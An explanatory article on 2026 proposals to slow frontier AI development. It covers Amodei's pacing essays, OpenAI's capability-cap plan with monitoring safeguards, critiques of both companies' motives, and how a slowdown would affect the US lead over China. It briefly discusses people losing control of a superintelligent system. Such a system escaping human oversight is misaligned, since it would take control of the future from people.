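In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both companies have been willing to give up some of their lead, but they decided for themselves when to stop and start again.

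### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with three proposals. AI companies would give independent evaluators inside the company much the same access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of progress. The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict China's access to chips.

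On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law based on five principles, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes in more detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of a model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before they sold it.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
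- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would check safety from inside each company.
- **A speed limit.** A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced one.
- **Pacing.** Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of capability until their safety measures had improved enough.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller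 research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait does not apply to safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. The difference follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, but none falls behind the others if they all have to wait.

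Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that people might lose control of even a system that shared human values perfectly if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise over time, but to pass each threshold, a developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what its models are doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set the thresholds.

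Perplexity is attractive as the basis for a rule because it is easy to measure and improves smoothly. But like training loss, it is a poor guide to particular abilities such as hacking. OpenAI accepts that regulators would also need other tests.

Neither proposal would stop the development of superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, but they did not propose to stop building more capable AI in the meantime. By contrast, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban.

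### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies compete for the lead while asking for limits on the competition. Amodei defends this by describing a "race to the top", in which other companies copy a leading company's good safety practices because recruits and customers start to ask for them. His main example is a policy of applying stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic was the first to publish one, and he says the other companies followed within a few months. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

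Thezvi objects that the second effect may be larger than the first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic makes others race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that a company could set a good example from second place. It also finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outside evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect.

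The timing of Amodei's essay also made some readers suspicious. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. On the day of the essay its shares rose 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

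Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original training schedule or will see when training begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the share sale. But in October Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in a legal document, which listed it among the risks to the business. A false statement there could have led to lawsuits, so the delay was probably real.

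A speed limit on AI development would tend to preserve a company's lead, while a cap on capability would tend to remove it. Suppose one company is four months ahead of another. If both have to wait 75 days before using each new model for research, the leader stays four months ahead. If both have to stop at a fixed level of capability, the follower catches up while the leader waits. Both proposals include thresholds that companies could pass by improving their safeguards, so the result would also depend on whether followers could copy the leader's safety work.

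It is hard to tell which company would benefit more, because outsiders don't know which has the better internal models. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and says that its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". A law that applied to everyone would reduce that disadvantage. But Congress may take years to pass one, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) warned in June that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time.

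### Would a slower leader lose its lead?

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China might overtake it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it looks, because Chinese companies depend on American progress. They train their models on the answers of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes get secrets through spies. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 without this help.

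The effect of a slowdown would depend on its form. If American companies kept developing models at the same speed but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. Limits on computing power would set the United States back more. Suppose that better software and additional chips together multiply a company's effective computing power by ten each year. Giving up half its chips would then delay it by about 3.6 months, or roughly half the present American lead, and it could also run fewer experiments afterwards. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up some but not all of the lead, partly because China is short of chips.

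Later releases would widen the gap between the models a company has and the models outsiders can test, so a first holder could keep its AGI secret for longer. Evaluators inside the company could reduce this danger if they had enough access and were free to report what they found.

These estimates also assume that AI keeps improving at about its present speed. Short leads have not given any company lasting control so far. During an intelligence explosion, though, a lead of the same length could give its holder a far greater advantage and would give it a much stronger reason not to pause.
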